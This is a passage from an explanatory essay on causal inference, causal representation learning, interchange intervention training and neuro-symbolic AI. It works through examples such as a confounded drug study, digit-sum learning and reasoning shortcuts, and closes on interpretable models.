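In model B, setting X by hand cuts its link to Z. Z is still a fair coin, so Y equals 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. But each of the four combinations of X and Y has the same frequency in both models, so no number of passive observations of X and Y can distinguish the models.

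Experiments also can't always settle what would have happened under different conditions. Suppose we know that model A is correct, we have just seen X = 1 and Y = 1, and we ask what Y would have been if X had been 0. If a single random event decides whether the copying fails, whatever the value of X, then the copying was working on this occasion and Y would certainly have been 0. If there is an independent random event for each value of X, the copying might have failed for X = 0, so Y would have been 0 with probability only 0.9. Every experiment that sets X gives the same frequencies in both cases.

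Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their causal hierarchy theorem that such gaps are the normal case. For almost every structural causal model with a given set of variables, another model matches it on everything at a lower level but differs from it on something at a higher level. As *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states the theorem, the exceptions have measure zero. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that there are no exceptions between the levels of observation and intervention. Observations never determine every effect of intervening without added assumptions. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out" expresses this need for assumptions.

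*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) poses a problem for the argument from compression. It constructs a family of systems in which a description of constant length is enough to answer questions about observations, but answering questions about interventions takes a number of bits that grows with the square of the system's size. A network could compress the observations perfectly without storing those bits. These systems are worst cases, so they show that a network can predict well without any grasp of interventions, but not how often this happens.

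Pearl (2018) goes further and lists seven tasks that he considers beyond the reach of systems that learn only associations. It is less clear how far this applies to today's networks, because the theorem is about a learner that has only data from a lower level, whereas language models are trained on reports of experiments and some agents run their own. Whether they acquire causal models unaided is therefore an empirical question.

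### How one assumption changes the answer

Bareinboim and colleagues describe an imaginary population in which a quarter of the people are naturally resistant to a disease. Only resistant people develop hypertension, and 95 percent of them do. Doctors usually give a drug to patients with hypertension and withhold it from the rest. Of the patients who take the drug, 74 percent survive, compared with 32 percent of those who don't.

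A network trained on these records would correctly learn that patients who take the drug survive more often. But if everyone were given the drug, only 25 percent would survive, compared with 40 percent if no one took it. The drug helps resistant patients and kills the others. Recorded survival is higher among those who take it because doctors give it mostly to resistant patients.

The same records give the right answer once we add one causal assumption, which is that doctors decide by looking at hypertension and at nothing else that affects survival. We can then compare patients within each group and weight the groups by their size. With Z for hypertension, X for the drug and Y for survival,

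P(Y=1 | do(X=x)) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | X=x, Z=z) P(Z=z).

| | Share of population | Survive with drug | Survive without drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| No hypertension | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |
| Weighted average | | 25% | 40% |

This example supports building in causal structure because a short assumption, which a doctor could supply, reverses the conclusion without any new data. But relying on that assumption is risky because the records cannot confirm it. If doctors were also responding to some unrecorded sign of resistance, the formula would give a wrong answer and nobody could tell from the table.

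### Learning the variables

In the drug example, someone has already chosen drugs, hypertension and survival as the variables, but a camera records only pixels. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) point out that most research on causality takes the variables as given. They propose that networks should learn the variables, and the causal links between them, from raw data such as images.

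Their hopes for this rest largely on the principle of independent causal mechanisms. We can write the joint distribution of a set of variables as a product with one factor for each variable given its causes:

P(x_1, …, x_n) = Π P(x_i | pa_i)

Each factor describes one mechanism. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) distinguishes two senses in which mechanisms are independent: changing one does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about another. If mechanisms are independent in these ways, a small change in the world should usually alter only a few factors. This is called the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis.

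If the doctors in the example start treating everyone, the survival rate among people who take the drug falls from 74 to 25 percent. The drug works exactly as before and only the prescribing mechanism has changed, but a network that had learned the old rate is now badly wrong. A model with separate mechanisms can replace the one for prescribing and keep the rest. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore expect such models to need fewer examples when they move to a new task or place.

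The hypothesis depends on having the right variables. If a camera lens gets dirty, one mechanism has changed, but every pixel may look different. So a network can't benefit from sparse changes until it has found a description of the world in which the changes are sparse.

Unlabelled data can't supply that description. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved this in 2019 for factors that vary independently, and a simple case shows why. Suppose pictures of a ball vary in size s and brightness b, which are independent and follow the same standard bell curve. Now define two new variables:

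u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Any program that draws the ball from s and b can be rewritten to draw it from u and v, since s = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2. Both programs produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no collection of pictures is evidence for one description over the other. The difference matters when someone intervenes. Swapping in a bigger ball changes s and leaves b alone, but changes both u and v. Locatello and colleagues showed that there are infinitely many descriptions like this one, in which every new variable depends on every old one.

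More pictures would therefore not help, but extra assumptions or a different kind of data might. For example, a method might use pictures taken before and after someone changes a single factor, or several kinds of measurement of the same scene. People can also name the variables themselves and train the network to use them.

### Interchange intervention training

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced interchange intervention training, a method based on causal abstraction, in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a network if its variables correspond to parts of the network and matching interventions on the two always have matching effects. The method makes this correspondence a goal of training.

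A network could add three numbers, a, b and c, in many ways. Suppose we want it to compute a + b as an intermediate step and then add c.

1. We write down the causal model: S = a + b, and the output is S + c.
2. We choose a group of neurons that is supposed to hold S.
3. We pick two inputs, a "base" of 1, 2, 3 and a "source" of 4, 5, 6.
4. We run the causal model on the source, which gives S = 9. We then run it on the base but with S set to 9, and the output is 9 + 3 = 12.
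5. We do the same to the network. We run it on the source, record the activity of the chosen neurons, run it on the base, and overwrite those neurons with the recorded activity.
6. We compare the network's output with 12 and use gradient descent to reduce the error.

Neither input has 12 as its ordinary answer, since the base adds up to 6 and the source to 15. A network whose chosen neurons held only a would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 and get a correction. One pair of inputs isn't enough, though. If the neurons held b + c, the swap would give 1 + 11, which is also 12. With 4, 5, 7 as the source, the correct answer is still 12, but a network that stored b + c would give 13. Training therefore repeats the procedure with many pairs. In symbols, it minimises

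Σ Loss( IntInv(C, base, source, V), IntInv(N, base, source, Π(V)) )

where C is the causal model, N the network, V the variable, Π(V) the neurons assigned to it, and IntInv the output after the swap. If this sum reaches zero over all pairs, the causal model is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network.

Geiger and colleagues show that a network can give correct answers without matching the intended causal model. They built a tiny network to compute "and", which is true only when both inputs are true. It gave the right output for all four possible inputs, but when they swapped internal values between inputs, it matched the causal model in only 26 of 32 cases. After a single training update of the new kind, it matched in all 32 and still answered every ordinary input correctly.

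Another test of interchange intervention training used a visual puzzle with four handwritten digits in a grid. The digit at the top left indicates which of the other three is the answer: 0 to 3 means the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left and 7 to 9 the bottom right. During training, certain digits never appeared in certain positions, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right. An ordinary image network scored 99.1 percent on the training grids and zero on test grids with the missing combinations. Interchange intervention training raised the test score to 93.93 percent.

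Most of that gain seems to have come from teaching the network that the four positions work alike, which could be done in more than one way. Geiger and colleagues allowed swaps between positions, so the network's internal record of a 2 at the bottom left could replace its record of the digit at the top right. This let the network practise the combinations missing from the training grids. When they allowed swaps only within the same position, the test score was 0.09 percent. When they left the network's internal activity alone and instead cut up the pictures and moved the pieces around, the score was 90.90 percent.

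In an experiment on logical relations between sentences, training on altered examples produced perfect answers, but the network matched the causal model poorly when its internal values were swapped. Interchange intervention training brought both accuracy and the match with the causal model close to 100 percent. A network can therefore answer perfectly without having the intended structure, so the structure has to be trained for. Gains were smaller on a third task, following commands in a grid world. The best version combined interchange intervention training with training to report the causal variables, raising accuracy on action sequences of a new length from about 6 to 26 percent.

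### Who supplies the variables?

The main objection to this route is that somebody has to choose the variables. Geiger and colleagues wrote each causal model themselves and chose where in the network to place its variables. For the digit puzzle, they had to place each variable directly above its part of the picture, and placing them in layers near the output did not work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method for people with type 1 diabetes, notes that different mappings between the causal model and the network can give different results. Sutton expects computation to outperform this kind of hand-built knowledge. Such knowledge is also unavailable for most of what networks learn from, since nobody has a list of the causal variables in a novel or a street scene.

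Even after the variables are named, a person or an algorithm still has to work out which ones cause which. *CausalArena* (2026) tests methods for this on measurements from a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose true causal links are known. GIES, an established method, used data from both observations and interventions and found 72 percent of the true links, but only 42 percent of the links it proposed were real. *CDFM* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a network trained entirely on artificial causal systems, which did well on light-tunnel data when given the measured variables.

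If causal representation learning worked, it would answer the objection, because the network would find the variables itself. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses a light tunnel to test whether it works. Until then, researchers had mostly evaluated new methods on artificial data that they generated to fit their own assumptions.

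The tunnel has a coloured lamp at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarising filters between them. Five settings determine the camera's pictures: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The amount of light that passes through the filters is roughly proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between them, and a small network can imitate the pictures convincingly. Since the experimenters control the five settings, they know what a successful method should find. An ordinary network trained with labels recovered all five settings from the pictures, which shows that the pictures contain the necessary information.

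Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families. They also ran each method on simulated data from the same settings that lacked the real device's noise.

The contrastive method learns from pictures taken under different interventions. The experimenters gave it 10,000 pictures from each of six conditions, one normal and five in which they had shifted a single setting. On simulated pictures it did fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.89 between the variables it found and the true ones. On real pictures the correlation fell to 0.29, and the causal links the method proposed changed greatly from one run to the next. Gamella and colleagues attribute this to noise from the flickering lamp and the camera, since the method assumes that the same settings always give the same picture.

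The multiview method looks for what several kinds of measurement have in common. It recovered the three colours from the camera and light sensors, but not the filter angles from the camera and angle sensors. An angle sensor's reading is almost the angle itself, but the method failed because the part of the system that processed the pictures had not captured the angles.

CITRIS, the third method, learns from sequences labeled with the setting changed at each step. Each variable it learns should predict its own setting with a score near 1 and the others with scores near 0. The score for the right setting averaged 0.09, and the highest score for a wrong setting averaged 0.62. CITRIS did about as badly on simulated data, so noise can't be the main reason.

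This is strong evidence against the methods as they stood, because the system was much simpler than the scenes the field hopes to handle. The experimenters had also reproduced the original results on artificial data and consulted the methods' inventors. They acknowledge that they generated the five settings from their own causal model, so they tested only the step from variables to measurements. They also acknowledge that, for the multiview method and CITRIS, they could not rule out that another architecture or more data would have helped. Passing such a test would also prove little about harder cases. *CausalVerse* (2025) lists ten earlier datasets for this kind of research, and the nine with a stated number of causal variables have at most ten each.

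### Replies to the objection

Gamella and colleagues think the theory is already quite advanced but the field lacks robust, reproducible software, so they do not conclude that the programme is hopeless. Their view fits the multiview result, where a network of the same design could predict the angles from the pictures when given labels. It fits the contrastive method less well, because its theory assumed there was no noise.

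Another reply is that a network need not recover the true variables exactly. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis* (2025) proposes treating learned variables as measurements of the real ones, as a thermometer reading is a measurement of temperature. A measurement is good enough for a causal question if substituting it for the true variable in the formula leaves the answer unchanged. In the drug example, a network could label hypertension 0 and its absence 1, or use any two other symbols, and the weighted averages would still be 25 and 40 percent. This requirement is easier to meet and reduces the need for human knowledge, but someone still has to specify the causal model that determines which formula to use.

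Defenders can also accept that people supply the variables but deny that this is a serious drawback. Medicine, engineering and much of science already have variables that have proved useful in many experiments, and it would be wasteful to make a network rediscover them. Schölkopf and colleagues add that the right level of detail depends on the task and on which interventions are possible, so there may be no single correct list of variables to find. Supplying variables by hand works well for a system that predicts blood glucose but helps little in building a general assistant.

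The hierarchy theorem implies that any system that correctly predicts the effects of interventions must have got its causal information from somewhere, whether from experiments, from text written by people who had done experiments, or from its design. The theorem gives no reason to prefer design over the other sources, but objectors who rely on scale also have to explain how the training data contains that information.

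### The understanding that causal structure should produce

If this route succeeds, it should produce what Freeborn calls causal understanding, which should extend to interventions that were not part of the system's training. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) adds the requirement that people be able to edit one of the system's internal mechanisms without changing the others, which they cannot do with a current network, although they can retrain it.

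Thomas proposes to represent each mechanism as an energy function, whose value is lowest when the variables fit the mechanism. The system settles into the state with the lowest total energy. To carry out do(Z = z), one assigns infinite energy to every other value of Z and lets the system settle again. Changes should then spread only to the effects of Z. In a model of the barometer and the storm, forcing the reading down should leave the storm as it was. Researchers can use such predictions to check whether a system has the promised structure. However, Thomas reports no experiments, and his argument that ordinary training systematically produces fractured representations is theoretical.

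Building in causal structure should reduce proxy dependence the most of the forms of fracture that Freeborn lists. A classifier with separate variables for the animal and the background, and a rule that the label depends only on the animal, would not rely on the grass behind a cow. Representational fragmentation should also decrease, since separate mechanisms need variables that can change separately. Symbolic misalignment should disappear wherever people have named the variables and trained the network to use them. That part of the system's understanding would be close to symbolic, since its causal model is explicit. Non-reducibility should decrease to the extent that one mechanism applies to many situations.

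Causal structure helps least with local fracturing. In the digit puzzle, an ordinary network still has to turn pixels into digits before the causal rule applies. If a small shift in the picture makes the network read a 3 as an 8, the system will apply the rule correctly to the wrong digit and look in the wrong corner. Symmetry constraints, another kind of built-in structure, address such shifts more directly.

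## The case for neuro-symbolic hybrids

Interchange intervention training pushes a network to imitate a rule that people have written down. A neuro-symbolic hybrid runs the rule as a program and uses a network for tasks that nobody knows how to write rules for, such as recognising a handwritten digit. If the network supplies the right symbols, the rule works for every input, however different from the training data.

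Early AI researchers hoped that rules alone would be enough. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) gives three reasons why this failed: people almost never have complete knowledge of a subject, they can seldom be certain that what they assert is true, and logic is poorly suited to raw data from cameras and microphones. Even a black-and-white picture of 16 × 16 pixels has 2^256 possible forms, far too many to cover with rules. Neural networks handle such data well, but Belle and Marcus don't think networks alone will be enough, however large they become.

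### What symbols add

Marcus is the cognitive scientist whose small network copied even numbers but not odd ones, and the argument he makes with Belle, a computer scientist, starts from the same kind of failure. They think logical reasoning depends on "variable and symbol substitutions". If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl, and the inference stays valid when we replace the names with any others. A logic program stores it once:

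taller(X, Z) ← taller(X, Y), taller(Y, Z)

In the rule "if X is taller than Y and Y is taller than Z, then X is taller than Z", the letters are placeholders. Assigning a particular person to a placeholder is called variable binding, and it lets the rule cover people who appear in no training example. The rule also composes, since its conclusion can serve as a premise when we apply it again, and anyone can check each step. Any program that compares heights can reuse the rule.

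Belle and Marcus add that networks need a lot of data, make it hard to include expert knowledge, and perform worse when conditions change. They conclude that a solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable", but their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. In the studies they cite, from 2022 to 2025, language models failed at planning and at carrying out long procedures, but newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Networks can also learn some substitution on their own. When McCoy and colleagues changed a 3 to an 8 inside a language model, the model usually gave the answer for the new number.

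The more durable argument for hybrids is that they can guarantee that outputs obey a constraint. A network gives some probability to outputs that break the constraint. Better training can make these violations rarer, but it can't rule them out as a program that generates only permitted outputs does. The guarantee matters more for train signals, where a rare illegal command can do harm, than for board games, where a rare illegal move is harmless.

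Belle and Marcus call the hybrid approach likely necessary for progress but not sufficient. They say it doesn't address causality by itself, although symbols are a convenient way to write down causal knowledge.

### Where the symbols go

The term "neuro-symbolic" covers very different systems. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports five categories proposed by the computer scientist Henry Kautz. One of them includes any system that takes in and puts out symbols, even if everything in between is neural, which would make every language model a hybrid. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term broadly and includes networks with built-in physical laws. Under definitions this broad, almost any success in AI would count in favour of hybrids, so none could show whether explicit symbols help. It is more useful to ask where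 the explicit symbols are in a system.

Symbolic rules can enter a hybrid through its training data. A symbolic program generates problems with correct solutions, and a network learns from them. However, the trained network is not guaranteed to follow the rules that produced its examples.

Symbolic rules can also be built into the learned model in two ways. In one, a layer of logic computes the final answer from the network's outputs, both in training and in use. In the other, the rules only add a penalty to the training loss. Logic tensor networks, for example, give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and train the network to make the rules as true as possible. Belle and Marcus warn that a network trained with such penalties may still break the rules after training.

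Finally, the symbols can be outside the network, in a tool or a checker. A language model might translate a word problem into Python and have a computer run it, or write a mathematical proof and submit it to Lean, a program that accepts only valid steps. The computer will run the Python correctly, but this doesn't check whether the model translated the problem correctly. Chiatti and colleagues say that language models are often unreliable at choosing tools and combining their results. Whether the model or the tool should get credit for a correct answer is a separate question.

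### Learning digits from their sums

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning, according to Scientific American. A real difficulty is that gradient descent needs quantities it can change a little at a time, while a logical rule is either satisfied or not. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by having the logic work with probabilities.

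Their best-known example is a system that sees two pictures of handwritten digits and has to give the sum. The training data contains the sums but never says which digit is in which picture. A programmer supplies the rule:

addition(X, Y, Z) ← digit(X, A), digit(Y, B), Z = A + B

The network only has to learn "digit", which assigns each picture a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. Suppose it thinks the first picture is a 3 with probability 0.8 and an 8 with probability 0.2, and that the second is a 5 with probability 0.9 and a 6 with probability 0.1. The logic then works out every possible sum:

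| Digits | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| 3 and 6 | 9 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| 8 and 5 | 13 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| 8 and 6 | 14 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |

If the correct sum is 8, the loss is −ln 0.72, or about 0.33. To see how this trains the digit reader, write p₁ and p₂ for its probabilities for the two pictures:

P(sum = 8) = Σ_k p₁(k) p₂(8 − k)

The derivative with respect to p₁(3) is p₂(5) = 0.9, so making "3" more probable makes the correct sum more probable. The derivative with respect to p₁(8) is p₂(0), which is zero here, so making "8" more probable doesn't help. The ten probabilities for a picture must add up to 1, so gradient descent moves probability from "8" to "3". Only one pair of digits in the table adds up to 8, so the correction is the same one the network would have got if someone had labelled the first picture "3".

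At the start of training, the network has much less information to use. If it gives every digit a probability of 0.1, the nine pairs that sum to 8, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0, are equally likely, so the example shows only that neither picture is a 9. Sums of 0 and 18 are more informative because only one pair produces each.

Manhaeve and colleagues compared this system with an ordinary network that chose directly among the 19 possible sums. The ordinary network learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. It improved when they made it process the two pictures separately with the same filters, but it didn't catch up. So part of the hybrid's advantage came from treating both pictures alike, and the rest presumably from the addition rule.

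The digit reader could also be reused. With a small change to the program, the system added three-digit numbers after training only on single digits. It was somewhat less accurate because errors accumulate. A reader that identifies 98 percent of digits correctly gets all six digits right about 89 percent of the time. In another experiment, the programmers wrote a sorting procedure and used the network only to determine whether to swap two numbers. After training on lists of two numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 without an error.

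These results answer LeCun's objection for small problems. However, the programmers did much of the work, since the network never had to discover addition or sorting. Computation also limits the approach, because the logic has to keep track of many combinations. Training the sorter to full accuracy took 11 seconds with lists of two numbers and 245 seconds with lists of six.

### The neuro-symbolic concept learner

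*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) applied a similar idea to questions about pictures. It used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders. An example question is "What is the color of the cube right of the red matte object?"

1. An object detector finds the objects, and a network turns each one into a vector.
2. A second network translates the question into a program: find the red matte object, find what is to the right of it, keep the cubes, and report the colour.
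3. A hand-written interpreter runs the program.

The system learns a vector for each concept, such as "red". It compares this with an object's colour vector to get a probability that the object is red. To count red objects, the interpreter adds these probabilities. Three objects with probabilities of 0.97, 0.94 and 0.03 give a count of 1.94. Because the count changes smoothly with the probabilities, training can use the error in a wrong answer to correct the network's representation of "red", and nobody has to label the objects by colour.

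Mao and colleagues compared the system with MAC and TbD, two neural systems of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| System | All training images | 10 percent of them |
|---|---|---|
| Concept learner | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| MAC | 98.9 | 67.3 |
| TbD | 99.1 | 54.2 |

Later accounts of these results don't quite agree with the original. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2025) repeats the 98.9 percent figure but puts the lead over all other systems at 14 percent. In the 2019 results, the lead was about 30 points, since the best competitor, a variant of MAC, scored 68.4 percent. Mao also told Nature in 2025 that a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy, while her method needs a tenth of that and still reaches 92 percent with 1 percent of the data. The claim about a tenth fits the 2019 experiment,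 but the 92 percent figure doesn't appear there, so it must come from other work.

Even the "10 percent" figure omits some of the data and human work involved. The team trained on 5,000 of the 70,000 images, but with 20 questions for each, or 100,000 questions in all. The object detector had already been trained on another 4,000 images with boxes marking the objects. People had also written the 13 operations of the programming language, listed the words that name concepts, and arranged the lessons from easy to hard. When the team removed the gradual increase in the number of objects from the lessons, the vision part did no better than guessing.

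The detector alone doesn't explain the savings. Mao and colleagues gave MAC the same object vectors, and with a tenth of the images it scored only 51.2 percent, though they think its design was poorly suited to such input. They attribute the savings to their system's built-in operations for counting and comparing, which the other systems had to learn. That seems right, and it means the savings depend on how much of a task people can program. On questions about real photographs, the concept learner did about as well as its competitors.

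The interpreter did help with harder questions. After training on short questions about scenes with fewer than six objects, the system answered 98.8 percent correctly when scenes and questions could be any size, against 91.9 percent for TbD. But symbols didn't stop the vision part from learning the wrong cue. In one version of CLEVR, the training cubes were only grey, blue, brown or yellow, and the cylinders only red, green, purple or cyan. A system that learned its concepts directly from these pictures told shapes apart by colour and did poorly when the colours were swapped. Freezing parts of the network that had been pretrained to separate colour from shape solved this problem.

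### How AlphaGeometry divides the work

These two systems use a network for perception and a program for reasoning. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind built to solve olympiad geometry problems, instead uses its network, a language model, to guide a symbolic deduction engine.

The engine applies known rules of geometry to a diagram until it has derived everything it can. Often that isn't enough, because the proof needs a point or line that isn't in the problem. Suppose a triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and we want to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. A common proof adds the midpoint D of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so they are congruent and the two angles are equal. One could add endless other points, and no simple rule picks out the useful ones. When the engine gets stuck, the language model suggests a point or line to add, and the engine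 starts deriving again.

This division works because an unhelpful point from the language model wastes time, but the engine still derives only what follows from the rules. The model can therefore guess freely, whereas its guesses could introduce errors if it wrote the proof alone.

AlphaGeometry also used its symbolic engine to produce training data. It generated random diagrams, had the engine derive facts about them, and worked backwards to find which points each proof had needed. This provided as many examples of useful added points as needed, without any human proofs. The method worked because geometry already had exact rules, which few subjects have.

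Chiatti and colleagues compare systems like this on four scales, abbreviated RAIL: how explicit the reasoning is, what assurances the system gives, how well people and the system can exchange knowledge ("interfacing"), and how the system combines learning with existing knowledge. Their best example is AlphaProof, a related DeepMind system that writes its proofs in Lean. Its assurances are very strong, since Lean checks every proof. A mathematician can easily give it a new lemma, a smaller result that helps with a larger proof, but AlphaProof can't explain why it proposed a lemma of its own. A hybrid can therefore find a completely transparent proof through an opaque process.

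### When the symbols mean something else

Mao and colleagues show one photograph where their system gave the right answer after looking at the wrong object, a dish instead of a cake. A single case like this could be luck, but a hybrid can also give the right answer every time while its symbols mean something other than intended. This is called a reasoning shortcut.

Suppose a network classifies two pictures, each showing a 0 or a 1, as bits a and b. The rule y = a XOR b then gives 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are the same. If the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, the system still gets every example right, because inverting both bits doesn't change whether they differ. More data won't help, because no example contradicts the inverted reading.

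*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of reading the symbols that fits the training data as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. It also shows how to count the shortcuts under idealised conditions, by listing every way of mapping true concepts to reported ones and keeping those that give the right answer on all the training examples. Every remaining mapping except the intended one is a shortcut.

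We can do this for XOR. If the network reads the two bits together, there are four possible inputs, and for each of them two of the four possible reports give the right answer. That makes 2⁴ = 16 successful readings, of which 15 are shortcuts. The remedies that Marconato and colleagues study reduce the number:

| How the network reads the bits | Successful readings | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Both together | 16 | 15 |
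| Both together, with different reports for different inputs | 4 | 3 |
| Both together, also trained to get a AND b right | 4 | 3 |
| One at a time, with the same reader | 2 | 1 |
| One at a time, with one picture labelled | 1 | 0 |

The requirement in the second row comes from training the network to reconstruct its input from its symbols, which it can't do if two inputs get the same report. The inverted reading still meets this requirement because it keeps all four inputs distinct. Reading one bit at a time with the same reader rules out almost every alternative except the inverted reading, and a single label rules that out too.

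Real concepts are harder to identify than bits. Marconato and colleagues describe a self-driving car that must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is on the road. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights will still make the car stop whenever it should. But if the same network is used in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians during one.

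This mistake is worse than inverting the bits. A network that swaps 0 and 1 keeps all the information but mislabels it, much as Othello-GPT represents pieces as "mine" and "yours" where a person would use black and white. We can correct the swap once we know about it. The car's network has merged two different things, so relabeling can't separate them.

Shortcuts also depend on which examples the training data contains. Suppose every training pair for the digit reader had one even and one odd digit. The network could then read each even digit as one higher and each odd digit as one lower. Every training sum would come out right, but the system would read 3 and 5 as 2 and 4 and report 6 instead of 8. Including pairs of equal digits would prevent this, because two copies of a digit add up to 8 only if the digit is 4.

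Marconato and colleagues found that shortcuts occur even with large and unbiased datasets, and that they affect several kinds of hybrid, because the main cause is the rules, not the method of applying them. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) reports that DeepProbLog learned shortcuts on a three-bit XOR task, where inverting any two bits leaves the answer unchanged. Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, but these systems were attractive partly because they avoided the need for such labels. Remedies that need no labels had limited success, and Marconato and colleagues found no remedy that works everywhere.

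*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces reasoning shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as XOR giving the same result when both bits are inverted. A standard solver can list every unintended assignment of meanings that satisfies all the rules, and a second procedure adds constraints until only the intended one remains. This is a real advance because designers can learn that their rules are too weak before they train anything. The method doesn't show whether a particular network has learned a shortcut that the rules allow, and somebody still has to know which extra constraints are true.

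### The price of writing things down

Adding constraints makes hybrids safer but increases the work people must do by hand. The best-known large-scale attempt at this work is Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984. Scientific American describes its aim as writing down common sense in a logical language, for example that every daughter is somebody's child, that parents love their children, and that people smile when they see someone they love. A program can then infer that seeing your daughter would make you smile. Cyc now holds more than 25 million such axioms, an average of over 1,600 for every day since the project began.

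Common-sense rules take a lot of work to write, and they also have exceptions. Some people don't love their children, and seeing someone you love doesn't always make you smile, so a chain of plausible rules can lead to a false conclusion. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, who is happy to use symbols where they help, told Nature that Cyc was "trying to turn common sense into math", and that this was almost surely a bad idea. Cyc is also a good example of what Sutton warns against, since people spent decades adding knowledge by hand while neural networks overtook symbolic systems.

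Defenders of hybrids can answer that most hybrids need far less. The addition rule fits on one line, and the concept learner needed 13 operations. Programs can also learn some rules from data, and language models can translate ordinary text into logic. Translation went badly in an early test, when Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to put a question about touching a blue object in Paris into Cyc's language. The result looked right, but one statement gave the date as the thing touching the object. Later models may well do better than GPT-3, which dates from 2020, but the risk remains because a solver draws conclusions from a bad translation just as it does from a good one.

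The knowledge is therefore easy to obtain where people already have exact rules, as in arithmetic, geometry, board games and software, but difficult or impossible to obtain for most of everyday life. Hybrids have achieved their strongest results in the areas with exact rules.

### Exact rules and learned symbols

Hybrids should produce understanding in two layers. The rules would unify many cases under a few principles, and they would be symbolic in Freeborn's sense because people can read and correct them. The network's ability to recognise a digit or choose a useful point would remain tacit.

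Non-reducibility should therefore shrink most, because one addition rule replaces a separate answer for every pair of digits. Local fracturing doesn't affect the rules, but a slightly altered picture can still make the network output a different symbol. Proxy dependence also moves into the network, as it did when a network used the colour of a CLEVR object to identify its shape. Representational fragmentation should decrease when designers give each property its own space, as Mao and colleagues did for colour and shape.

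Symbolic misalignment is the hardest to judge because a hybrid's variables have human names, which make it look aligned even when the names are wrong, as they are in a reasoning shortcut. Freeborn's third condition requires stable links between the parts of a model and the parts of its target, and in a hybrid those links depend on the network. A hybrid with perfect rules can still fail the condition, as the car does when its symbol for a red light also responds to pedestrians. An engineer who read the car's reasoning would find a valid argument for stopping and have no reason to suspect a problem, so hybrids need separate tests of what their symbols respond to.

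## The case for interpretability constraints

The network inside a hybrid is as opaque as any other. Researchers can train it in the usual way and then use probes and similar tools to study what it computes, which is called post-hoc interpretability. Or they can put an interpretability constraint on the training so that the finished network is readable.

### Explaining a model or building a readable one

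In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) made the well-known argument that people should use models that are interpretable in themselves instead of trying to explain black boxes. A black box is a model whose calculations are too complicated for people to follow, or whose owner keeps them secret. Rudin thinks that trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do catastrophic harm.

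An explanation that is simpler than the model should be distrusted because it must differ from the model in some cases. If it never did, we could use the explanation instead of the model. Suppose a short rule reproduces 95 percent of a black box's bail decisions. One defendant in twenty then gets a reason that can't be the real one, since it would have led to a different decision.

Rudin's argument is mostly about high-stakes decisions on structured data, such as a table with a row for each patient and columns for age and blood pressure. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also treats high-stakes decisions separately. It says that the field developed around low-stakes tasks like reading handwriting and placing advertisements, and that high-stakes decisions probably never need a black box. In one of its examples, Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index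 with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires.

This argument doesn't carry over easily to language models. A doctor knows what the columns of a medical table mean, but a single pixel or word fragment means very little. Nobody has a short list of rules for writing an essay, either.

Freeborn argues that readable networks are useful whatever the stakes, because interpretability can show whether a network's competence rests on reusable structure or on shortcuts, which a test score often can't. For instance, someone who could read the cow classifier would notice that it relies on grass without having to test it on a photo of a cow on a beach.

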